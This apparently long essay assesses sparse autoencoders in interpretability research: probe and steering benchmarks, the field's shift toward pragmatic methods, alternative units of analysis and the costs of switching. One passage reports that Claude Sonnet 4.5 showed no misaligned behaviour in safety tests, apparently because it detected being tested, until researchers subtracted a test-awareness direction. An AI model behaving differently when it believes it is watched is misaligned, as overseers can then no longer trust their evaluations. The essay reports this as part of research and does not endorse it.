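The team compared ordinary linear probes, which use every number in the activation, with SAE probes, which use only a few selected latents. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful parts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

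Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, with a 0.999 chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

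One possible explanation is that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept in the model, so a probe has to combine many weak clues. Suppose each of 100 latents shifts by 1 when a request is harmful but varies by about 5 for unrelated reasons. One latent's signal is a fifth of its noise. If the noise is independent across latents, summing 20 of them gives a signal of 20 against noise of 5 × √20, or about 22, while summing all 100 gives 100 against 50. If so, the SAE could be working perfectly and still perform worse. Another possible explanation is that the model does have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right and suspected a mixture.

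The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated harmful from harmless prompts very well and seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned the same false clue.

Smith and colleagues then announced that they would stop prioritizing SAE research. They wrote that their experiment alone didn't justify the decision, but that other groups had reported similar failures on probing, steering and unlearning. They also argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and they were pessimistic about transcoders too. They said they would keep SAEs in their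 toolkit and might return to the research if somebody made progress on the main problems.

The team with some of the largest investments in the old approach was among the first to change its mind in public, which doesn't look like lock-in. But a linear probe is about the easiest thing for a researcher to switch to, and it is not meant to list a network's parts. The team had stopped pursuing a better list of parts, at least for a while, without adopting a rival one. It also kept supplying the old list, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

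### Was it a test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment instead tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of those parts might still generalize no better than an ordinary one. He thought a negative answer should lower hopes for interpretability in general, and that there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. He also said that a probe used only as a classifier isn't really interpretability, because nobody looks at the direction it finds.

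A member of the DeepMind team replied that it mattered how far SAE probes fell short of linear probes. A small gap would have been fine, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't one.

Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his objection doesn't reach another of the team's results.

The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of probe could use every dimension, so the difference can't come from restricting a classifier to a few concepts. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered more for unfamiliar ones, which is a fault in SAEs rather than in interpretability.

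Neither side defended latents as the true units. Marks was content to treat an SAE as a fancy way of clustering activations, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and said he had always used SAEs that way. Someone on the DeepMind side described SAEs in nearly the same way. Marks acknowledged that the many people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had a lot to reconsider.

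Marks himself argues for using SAEs when nobody has the data to isolate a concept. In earlier work, he and his co-authors had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They removed the gender information by reading the latents' labels and switching some latents off, without any examples labelled by gender. A linear probe would have needed those examples. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than it looked.

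### AxBench and the replies to it

Two months before DeepMind's post, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) reported that even simple methods beat SAEs at steering. It grades each steered answer from 0 to 2. Here are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B from AxBench and from a reply a few months later.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
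| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench tested it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the reply, before filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the reply, after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, outperformed the SAE at both layers. The researcher averages the activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

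Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mostly detect a pattern in the input, others mostly affect what the model writes, and few do both. For example, one latent was active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". When they turned up a latent that promoted the word "hair", the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

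To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 words that each latent's direction promotes most. They amplified each latent while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely those words became. This takes one model run per latent and no labelled data. The last row of the table includes only latents that scored at least 0.1.

The filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31 the SAE score rose by 0.330, from 0.140 to 0.470, but 0.247 of that rise was present without filtering, so it must come from other differences in how the two teams steered. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Each AxBench concept belongs to one latent, so removing a latent seems to remove its concept from the test. If so, the filtered SAEs were tested on fewer and probably easier concepts than LoRA was.

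Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels as well. AxBench had used labels that Neuronpedia's language models wrote for Gemma Scope. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for a latent that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

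With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several of the sites. It still did worse than prompting. When they tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's labels, they got roughly AxBench's original result, which is good evidence that the choice of latents and labels makes a large difference. But they compared their 50 best matches with LoRA's average over a different set of concepts, so it is doubtful that SAEs have caught up. The claim in the paper's title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", overstates its results.

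Both replies improved SAE steering without training a new dictionary, and Jørgensen and Hansen could run most of their experiments within a day on one high-end machine. So shared tooling had been making latents look worse than they were. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the lock-in claim, but it also shows how much a field's judgment of a unit can depend on unchecked labels.

The repairs also bring back the supervision that SAEs were supposed to avoid. Jørgensen and Hansen need tagged posts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents by their correlation with a behaviour isn't enough, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction steer about equally well. That may be useful, but training the probe already gives a researcher a direction to steer with.

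### Known and unknown concepts

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned the retreat from SAEs into a general policy. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected with future ones, and try the simplest methods first.

The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and concluded that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. It learned much more once it applied SAEs to a specific task. On this account, the team's mistake was in what it measured. It stayed with SAEs because its metrics kept improving, though nobody knew what the improvement meant, and not because switching would have been difficult.

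The post's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about real use. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts.

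In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that SAEs are "pretty great" if you don't know what is going on in a model and want ideas, but work less well than probes and steering vectors if you already know which concept you want to detect or change. Many researchers now make the same distinction.

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and their co-authors had made the same distinction six months earlier in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. Peng, Movva and colleagues then developed it in *Position* (2026) into a list of uses in auditing, fairness and social science. The 2025 paper's example of a known concept is whether a text mentions dogs, which can be detected by collecting texts about dogs and training a probe. Someone who wants to know how two piles of text differ has nothing to label, but a list of latents at least provides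 candidate differences. DeepMind's question-mark latent is an example.

The distinction fits the evidence well, but the half about unknown concepts has less support, because researchers have compared SAEs with simple methods many times on known concepts and much less often on unknown ones. In the comparisons on unknown concepts, the advantage of SAEs sometimes shrank. Smith and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and others, who found the same kind of flaw in a data set by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Marks reports that plain semantic search was a good baseline in a game where teams had to discover a model's hidden goal. So SAEs are useful for discovery, but it is much less clear that they are the best tool for it.

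Some researchers think the pragmatists gave up too much. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs in 2024, published a defence of the ambitious goal of understanding networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between Gao's and the pragmatists', and introduces Predictive Concept Decoders. These keep the same kind of unit as SAEs, turning each of a model's activations into a short list of concepts, but they choose the concepts for a different reason. SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation, while the decoders are trained to produce lists that help a second model predict what the first will do.

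### A sudden change of opinion

The most pointed account of how opinion changed is in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a rap by Christopher Potts, who co-wrote AxBench. He wrote it after a colleague joked that Jørgensen and Hansen's paper was a diss track. He dates the period when people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, roughly from Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration to DeepMind's post. Junior researchers he met in those months were baffled to hear that there was any other way to do interpretability.

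Potts says that the field committed fully to SAEs without a record of empirical successes, and he had said so publicly in August 2024. It later struck him that negative results from outsiders had little influence. Attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticize SAEs, and the change was so abrupt that he calls it irrational too.

He isn't neutral, since he works on rival methods and his own benchmark was one of the results he thinks people ignored. He also offers impressions, not counts. But if he is roughly right about the timing, switching costs can't have been the main thing keeping researchers from changing course, because the dictionaries, software and courses were the same the day after DeepMind's post as the day before. The post changed what researchers could expect other researchers to do. This is closer to Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia, which a signal from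 a prominent member can be enough to end.

Potts also blames the field's attachment to the idea that it is "preparadigmatic". Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn had argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Potts is sympathetic, but he points out that without benchmarks, an unknown group has no way to get attention for a new idea, while a famous laboratory gets attention whatever it does.

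Lee Sharkey, whose Conjecture team published the first report on SAEs for language models, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field had already gone through one paradigm and was in its second. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers share a paradigm (a set of assumptions, methods and model problems) until results that don't fit it, called anomalies, accumulate and cause a crisis. In his view, the first paradigm treated neurons as the units of analysis, and its anomaly was polysemantic neurons. The second combined superposition with SAEs, and by 2025 it had its own anomalies, such as persistent reconstruction error and latents that split as dictionaries grew. He hoped that a third would come from decomposing a network's weights.

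Lock-in is possible on Sharkey's account because he thinks interpretability has had paradigms, and a field without one has no ontology to be locked into. His account also allows an explanation other than lock-in for much of the persistence. Kuhn thought that scientists are usually right not to drop a paradigm at the first anomaly, and that they don't drop it at all until they have another to move to. Researchers who kept using latents in 2025 may have been waiting for something better. Sharkey has an interest here, because the third paradigm he proposed is his own line of research. But he also moved on from SAEs when few people had more of their reputation tied to them.

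### What might replace latents

Parameter decomposition, the method Sharkey favours, splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. The goal is to find pieces that add up to the original weights, with the network needing only a few of them on any one input. Suppose a layer multiplies the first number of its input by 2 and the second by 3. One could split it into a piece that only doubles the first number and a piece that only triples the second. On the input (1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 0), and the first piece alone produces that. One could also split the doubling into two halves and attach one half to the tripling. The pieces would still add up to the original weights, but the input (1, 0) would now need both, so the first split is better by the method's criterion.

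The pieces are parts of the network itself, which is an advantage over latents. If they add up exactly to the network's weights, no error node is needed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's 2025 version, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns how far each piece can be shrunk on a given input without changing the output. It tests this by shrinking the unneeded pieces by random amounts. They demonstrated it on small networks with known structure. As with SAEs, the split depends on the training rule, so someone still has to show that the rule matches how networks work.

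Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the latents with sentences. An "activation verbalizer" turns an activation into a written description, and an "activation reconstructor" tries to turn the description back into the activation. The method needs no fixed list of parts and no separate labels. However, a description may be good enough to rebuild an activation and still mislead a reader. Quality also seems to depend on the model's size. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried an autoencoder that Andy Xu had trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but they couldn't use it to show the model planning a poem.

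The Jacobian lens is also Anthropic's work. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses such a table to show which concepts a model represents internally but has not written. Lin and Chanin give the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, and "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list. A user can also swap one concept for another at chosen layers. Each model needs its own fitted lens, but this doesn't require training and labeling a dictionary.

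The remaining two are old. ICA Lens brings back independent component analysis, the best of the alternatives Cunningham and colleagues tried in 2023. Neuronpedia started out as a reference for neurons, and three years later, in November 2026, it announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. Potts offers, as a personal opinion, a reason why neurons may deserve another look. Most recent language models use "gated" layers, in which one calculation determines whether a neuron is on and another determines how strongly. In his view, this makes the layers themselves resemble SAEs, so there is less need to train a separate one.

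| Method | Unit | Existing equipment it can use | What somebody must make for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the weights | The model and its training text; perhaps the format for sharing graphs | The decomposition, labels and most of the tools |
| Natural language autoencoder | A written description | Hook points | A verbalizer and a reconstructor |
| Jacobian lens | A concept on a ranked list | Hook points | A fitted lens |
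| ICA Lens | A direction | Hook points, pages of example texts, lists of promoted words | The components and their labels |
| Neurons | A neuron | The same as ICA Lens | Only example texts and labels |

Researchers can't reuse Gemma Scope's dictionaries or the labels on its latents with any of these units, and the remaining tools are least suited to a unit that is a piece of the weights.

### Counting what Neuronpedia lists

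Neuronpedia's home page gives a rough measure of what researchers were sharing. The copy of 28 November 2026 lists 37 releases. Judging by their titles, 28 of them, or about three quarters, are sparse dictionaries (SAEs, transcoders or close relatives) or tools built on them.

Two cases are debatable, and deciding either differently would change the total by one. According to Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page, the AxBench entry holds directions from ReFT-r1, a method that learns each direction from labelled examples, so it goes with the others even though it sounds like a collection of SAEs. "Temporal Feature Analysis" goes with the dictionaries, though its design is unusual.

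The total also mixes old entries with new ones. Releases usually stay on the list, so most of it reflects what people made when SAEs were most popular. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, helps to separate the two. Its 2026 headlines and the announcement on the site's home page together name ten of the 37 releases. Only two are sparse dictionaries: Gemma Scope 2 and a set for tracing circuits through attention. The other eight are the Assistant Axis (a single direction related to a model's character), OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, natural language autoencoders, HeadVis (which displays attention heads), the Jacobian lens, a research interface called Drift Calibrator, ICA Lens and the neurons.

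That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the May and June headlines also mention "more SAEs" without naming them. A list that seems to run from newest to oldest has seven SAE releases above Temporal Feature Analysis, which the blog announced in November 2025. If all seven came out in 2026, the figures are as follows.

| | Sparse dictionaries | Other | Share of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
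| Up to the end of 2025 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 2026 | 9 | 8 | 53% |

If some of the seven are older, the share for 2026 is even lower. So the 2026 additions were much more varied than what was there before, though they still included SAEs.

The Jacobian lens spread quickly, which suggests that the field is not closed to new units. It launched on a Monday in July 2026, and by that Friday Neuronpedia supported it for 12 models and offered pre-fitted lenses for 36. By October the blog was announcing an improved version.

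However, the lens had unusual backing, since Anthropic both developed it and helps fund Neuronpedia. Four of the eight other entries from 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. This is the situation Liebowitz and Margolis described, in which a sponsor with enough money pays the early costs of a new standard. A small group with an equally good unit might have had to wait much longer.

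The list doesn't include any parameter decomposition. Lock-in could explain this, since parameter decomposition fits the existing tools worst. But the method may also be too new or require too much compute to run on the models that Neuronpedia covers, or its developers may prefer to publish elsewhere.

A list of releases has other limits as evidence. It counts Gemma Scope 2, a very large collection of dictionaries, as one entry, the same as Drift Calibrator. It doesn't show how many people use each release, and an SAE from 2024 may have no users left. It leaves out probes and steering vectors that researchers train for one project and never share, which are what DeepMind recommended. Neuronpedia's staff decide what to host, so the list partly reflects their interests and collaborators.

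### Correction, merit or cost

For known concepts, the field corrected itself fairly quickly. AxBench and DeepMind's experiment appeared within three months of each other, and before the end of the year the team behind Gemma Scope was advising everyone to try prompts, probes and steering vectors first. Researchers took about ten months to turn against a tool on which they had spent a lot of money. The correction could have come sooner. Potts had asked for evidence in 2024, and he attributes the delay to fashion and deference.

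Why people kept training SAEs is harder to explain. A dictionary for Gemma 2 is useless for Gemma 4, so people who train SAEs on a new model aren't protecting an old investment in latents, and they could have spent the same money on another unit of analysis. Alibaba, which released a set of SAEs called Qwen Scope for its own models, could presumably have afforded any method. This suggests that people still find SAEs worth having, most likely for discovery.

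But skills and software do carry over from one model to the next. Four of the seven recent SAE releases came from David Chanin, who also maintains SAELens. Another SAE is probably much less work for him than a first parameter decomposition. He may also think SAEs are better, and a list of releases doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Compatibility is just as hard to separate from merit as a reason for choosing SAEs, since a new SAE works with Neuronpedia and SAELens immediately.

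Anthropic's researchers used probes, SAE features and activation verbalizers together when testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (2026), the company's published account of those tests. This suggests that new methods may supplement SAEs rather than replace them. Anthropic had developed an alternative to SAE features and had the resources to drop them, but it kept using them. Its decision fits the view that SAEs are still good for some purposes, and also the view that dictionaries cost very little to keep using once a company has paid to build them.

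Nobody in these public exchanges seems to prefer another unit but stay with latents because of the difficulty of switching. Smith and colleagues moved to other methods when they lost confidence in SAEs, Sharkey moved to parameter decomposition, and Marks and Peng's group defend SAEs because they find them useful. But these are established researchers who can choose their own projects. A student who learned interpretability on Gemma Scope, has one GPU and needs a result by the summer has less freedom to switch, and such students seldom write posts explaining their choice of methods.

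## What a change of units would cost, and how to keep it cheap

Neuronpedia's page for latent 23687 of an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M attaches a label to that number, "references to configuration files and installation processes", which GPT-4o-mini wrote. The page also records where in the model the SAE reads, which public text collection supplied the examples, and how much text Neuronpedia ran (32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens). If somebody retrains the SAE, the old number and label won't refer to anything in the new one. But the model, the text and the place in the model stay the same, so building a new page takes only computing time.

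Models, prompts, stored activations, hook points and task-based tests such as AxBench remain usable after a change of units, while feature labels, feature IDs cited in papers and attribution graphs go out of date. A program can compute a new graph, but someone has to group and interpret its parts again.

Thresholds are easy to overlook. Suppose a company's monitor raises an alarm whenever one latent exceeds 3. The old latent measures activations along the direction (1, 0), and its closest counterpart in the new dictionary measures them along (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they count as a match under the usual 0.7 rule.

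| Activation | Old latent | New latent |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 |

The old monitor raises an alarm only for the first activation, but the new one raises an alarm for both. No other threshold would separate them, because the two new readings are equal. The company would have to retest the monitor on labelled examples and might need to combine several latents.

The work of changing habits and teaching material is harder to estimate. A course can switch from one SAE library to another with small changes to its exercises, but switching to pieces of weights would require new exercises, and the teachers would first have to learn the method.

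### Retraining a library of one million latents

To see which costs are large, suppose a laboratory retrains a dictionary of one million labelled latents from a new random seed. The dictionary, the analyses that depend on it, and the prices for labour, computing and storage are all hypothetical.

The laboratory first has to match old latents to new ones. Song and colleagues needed a few hours to match 65,536 latents with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. A million latents would take about 3,550 times as long, or more than a year if the smaller job took three hours. Matching each old latent to its nearest neighbour among the new ones, and allowing two old latents to share a match, is much faster. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that this gave nearly the same set of matched latents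 as the Hungarian algorithm. A graphics processor can match a million latents this way in minutes.

The share of latents that match is uncertain. Gerasimov's team trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and found only 30% overlap between two larger SAEs. Overlap tends to fall as dictionaries grow, so 75% is probably too high for a dictionary of a million latents. The example uses both figures.

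In July 2024, EleutherAI reported that labelling a million latents cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking each label on five passages added $125 and $2,540 respectively. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later estimated $200 for labels alone, which is in the same range.

Finally, suppose that 500 analyses each rely on ten latents, and that redoing one analysis takes a day's work at $500. An analysis can be kept unchanged only if all ten of its latents have a match. If each latent independently has a 75% chance of a match, the chance that all ten match is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so only about 28 of the 500 analyses can be kept. The table's last column covers a move to pieces of the network's weights, assuming a million pieces and no matches.

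| | New seed, 75% match | New seed, 30% match | Pieces of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units to label | 250,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labels and one quick check | $71 to $1,485 | $200 to $4,158 | $285 to $5,940 |
| Analyses to redo | 472 | 500 | 500 |
| Labour for the analyses | $236,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 or more |

Training a new SAE adds relatively little to the cost. Korznikov and colleagues trained 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. If training time grows in proportion to both the number of latents and the number of tokens, training a million latents on 8 billion tokens would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, or $5,200 at $2 an hour.

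People's time is therefore by far the largest cost. Reusing the old labels would save at most about $4,500, so the laboratory may as well relabel everything and use the matches only to translate addresses.

The labour figure is probably too high. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents are active more often than unstable ones and carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, so researchers have probably used stable latents more in their analyses. If each latent in an analysis has a 95% chance of a match, about 60% of the analyses can be kept, and redoing the rest costs about $100,000. Researchers also don't need to redo analyses that no one relies on any more.

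The labeling prices, on the other hand, are too low for careful work. EleutherAI's own experiments used 70 passages per latent, which would raise the price of checking labels to between $1,750 and $35,560 per million latents. Latents that rarely activate also need more text. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 SAE with about 131,000 latents, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never activated.

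A latent's closest match in another SAE may affect the model's output differently, even if the two latents point in similar directions. Li tested this on two image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed that of its closest match from an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

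Li could predict most of these results from the latents' directions, but only by requiring a cosine of at least 0.96 between the directions they write and 0.71 between those they read. A rule that Li added later, which compares what the two latents contribute on sample images, was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for the cosines. The percentages may differ for language models, but a cosine threshold of 0.7 looks much too lenient for reusing an intervention. Li couldn't tell whether a counterpart keeps the same name, because Li could name too few latents from the images' annotations.

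### Moving to pieces of the weights

"No match" is a slight exaggeration for parameter decomposition, because a piece of the weights that reads one direction and writes another might resemble a transcoder latent. Someone could look for such pairs, but the laboratory couldn't count on finding any.

The labelling prices also apply only if existing software works on the new units. It can if each piece has a number for every word, such as how much the output depends on that piece. But labels usually describe the text on which a unit is active, and a unit that performs a step in a calculation may be active on text with no clear pattern. EleutherAI found a latent that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. Only the words it promoted, such as "her", "she" and "herself", showed that it was related to female pronouns. Labelling pieces of weights may require this kind of evidence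 more often, which would make each label more expensive.

The largest unknown is the cost of decomposing a model with billions of parameters, because the 2025 demonstrations were on small networks and are a poor basis for an estimate. The first laboratory to try would also have to write much of the software for storing, displaying and comparing the pieces.

### What 34 hook points can carry

In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that runs its site. Lin (2026) writes in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it has 34 hook points where users can read and change activations, with the same names in every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. It builds on vLLM, a program for generating text quickly. Lin reports that it ran a Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as the widely used Transformers library did.

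Neuronpedia uses the same engine for Jacobian lenses, natural language autoencoders, circuit tracing and steering. Because these methods all start from activations, a lab that replaces one SAE with another, or an SAE with a lens, can keep the code that loads the model, finds the right place in it and writes changes back. Common names also save work across models. Five methods and ten models would need 50 adapters if each pair had its own, but with common names 15 are enough, one for each method and one for each model.

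Hook points are much less useful for splitting up weights. In the earlier example of a layer that doubles the first number of its input and triples the second, the input (1, 1) gives (1, 1) at the hook point before the layer and (2, 3) at the one after it, however the layer is split into pieces. A researcher who already has a "tripling" piece can still test it through the hook points, because subtracting its contribution, (0, 3), from the output has the same effect as removing the piece from the weights.

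Finding the pieces is harder, because the training program has to test and adjust many of them together repeatedly. An engine for reading and changing activations doesn't do that by itself, and Lin doesn't list weight decomposition among its uses. The obstacle is the lack of shared software for splitting up the weights, since anyone who downloads an open model already has the weights themselves.

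So the field may be more attached to activations than to SAEs. Two other tools for examining models as they run, *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) and *vLLM-Lens*, also support methods that work on activations, such as steering and probes. Natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens, ICA Lens and neurons all describe activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe a network's learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by step. On that description, an explanation of only the activations covers the intermediate results and may miss the algorithm that produces them.

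Activations change with the prompt, so they can show what a model is doing in a particular case, which is what a safety monitor needs. Even parameter decomposition uses inputs to work out which pieces matter. Researchers could therefore continue to prefer activations for good reasons. That preference still makes it harder to switch to weights, because those who switch have to build tools that everyone else can download.

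### Cheap precautions

Keeping every activation would be wasteful. At $20 per terabyte a month, the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind handled for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month to store. A sample of activations from one place in the model, with 5,000 two-byte numbers for each of 10 million tokens, takes up 100 gigabytes and would cost $2 a month. Researchers can recompute the rest if they also keep the text and the exact version of the model. Decode, the project behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, already offers more than 4 terabytes of public data.

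A stored sample of activations also helps catch software errors. Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's results for more than 50 models with those of other engines, and Lin reports that this exposed several wrong outputs in the others. If a researcher recomputes everything with new software and has no old activations for comparison, they might attribute a difference to the new unit when it comes from a bug.

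Authors who cite a latent by number could publish its reading weights, offset, threshold and writing direction, which take up about 10 kilobytes for activations of 2,560 numbers. For a JumpReLU SAE, such as those in the first Gemma Scope, that is enough for anyone to compute the latent without the rest of the dictionary. It isn't enough for a TopK SAE, where a latent is active only if its value is among the k largest.

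Libraries with dated versions also need tables that translate old latents into new ones, and matching them one to one works poorly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, then tried to rebuild one run's graph of influences between latents using another run's latents. On a scale where 1 is an exact copy and 0 is no better than an empty graph, pairing each latent with at most one counterpart scored 0.22, while writing each latent as a weighted sum of several scored 0.57.

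Translation also suffers because graphs keep only active latents. On the part of the graph involving the first run's active latents, the weighted sums scored 0.85 when they could use all of the second run's latents, but 0.47 when limited to its active ones. Li's SAEs kept only the 32 strongest latents per word, dropping the 33rd even if it was nearly as strong as the 32nd, and another seed may reverse their order. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, but this requires storing about 1,600 extra latents per word.

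Somebody has to maintain such tables, as paid curators maintain the Gene Ontology's terms. Stable dictionaries would reduce this work. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and scored about as well on SAEBench. This method takes several training runs instead of one, but the extra effort is small compared with the labour in the example. However, the latents left out tend to be rarer, and a safety audit may need some of them.

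### Testing rivals and paying for them

The three partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues propose as baselines would take about 36 hours to train at the scale they used, or $72 at $2 an hour. Covering all five sparsity levels they tested would cost $360. A benchmark could easily require these baselines for every new SAE design. For other units of analysis, someone would first have to design a fair equivalent, such as random pieces that still add up to the network's weights. The requirement should apply to established designs too, because otherwise it would only make new ones more expensive to introduce.

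Opening a benchmark to any method mostly takes programming. The benchmark could accept a function that scores a text and another that edits the model's behaviour, instead of an SAE. Good tasks with known answers are harder to find. SAELens has added SynthSAEBench, which according to Neuronpedia provides 16,000 synthetic features for checking SAEs against ground truth. But a benchmark that supplies only artificial activations can't test a method that splits weights. An open version could start from small networks whose builders already know how they work.

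Researchers can also study the same question with two decompositions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and testing it with evidence from neighbouring levels. In their example, researchers could still read details of a task from a group of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details. Anyone who had studied only the excluded neurons would have missed this.

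Suppose both an SAE and independent component analysis indicate that a model works out "Texas" before it answers "Austin". If researchers later abandon one of these methods, the other still supports the finding. The two methods should rest on different assumptions, because two SAEs of the same design can produce the same error. A second decomposition roughly doubles the labour, so it makes most sense for findings that other people will build on. Hu and colleagues argue from examples and don't test whether their procedure leads to better explanations.

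Having a second decomposition at hand also removes the temptation to keep changing the descriptions of parts when the decomposition is at fault. Sharkey and colleagues note that when a hypothesis about a part fails, researchers can revise either their description of the part or the decomposition. At EleutherAI's prices, a new description costs at most a third of a cent, while a new dictionary costs thousands of dollars in the example.

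Funding for rival methods matters most where the first users would otherwise pay for work that everyone else can reuse. A funder could pay for the first decomposition of a popular model's weights, together with labels and a viewer. A sensible funder would start with a small model and pay for a large one only if the method does well on open tests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic", with theoretical work alongside exploratory experiments. Grants for rival methods would support that variety, but some of the money would go to methods that turn out worse than SAEs. Donations to shared tools, such as the donations Decode asks for, also help rival methods if the tools accept their units.

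### What shared units are good for

If the field changed its units every year, researchers would spend much of their time redoing old work. When two groups use the same dictionary, one can check the other's claim about a latent by loading that latent. If each group has its own dictionary, a disagreement could come from the model, the text or the dictionary, and finding out which takes further work. Ten groups with private dictionaries would need 45 translation tables to compare every pair directly, but only ten if each group translated its latents into a shared reference.

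Shared units also make it worthwhile to build tools for replication. One Neuronpedia update listed a program for replicating interpretability papers and one for comparing latents side by side. Song and colleagues support the reuse of what they call foundation SAEs, but want the developers to report how well separate training runs agree, because otherwise many projects could rely on chance results of a single run. They also found that dictionaries which agree more closely have more similar automatic labels, so greater stability across runs should make it easier to compare findings from different libraries.

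The field can get these benefits without keeping one unit permanently. It can set strict standards for hook points, texts, file formats and tasks, because these are useful whatever the unit is. A dictionary can be the default for several years if it has a version number and a translation table for its successor. Researchers then have time to build on one another's work, and the eventual change is easier.

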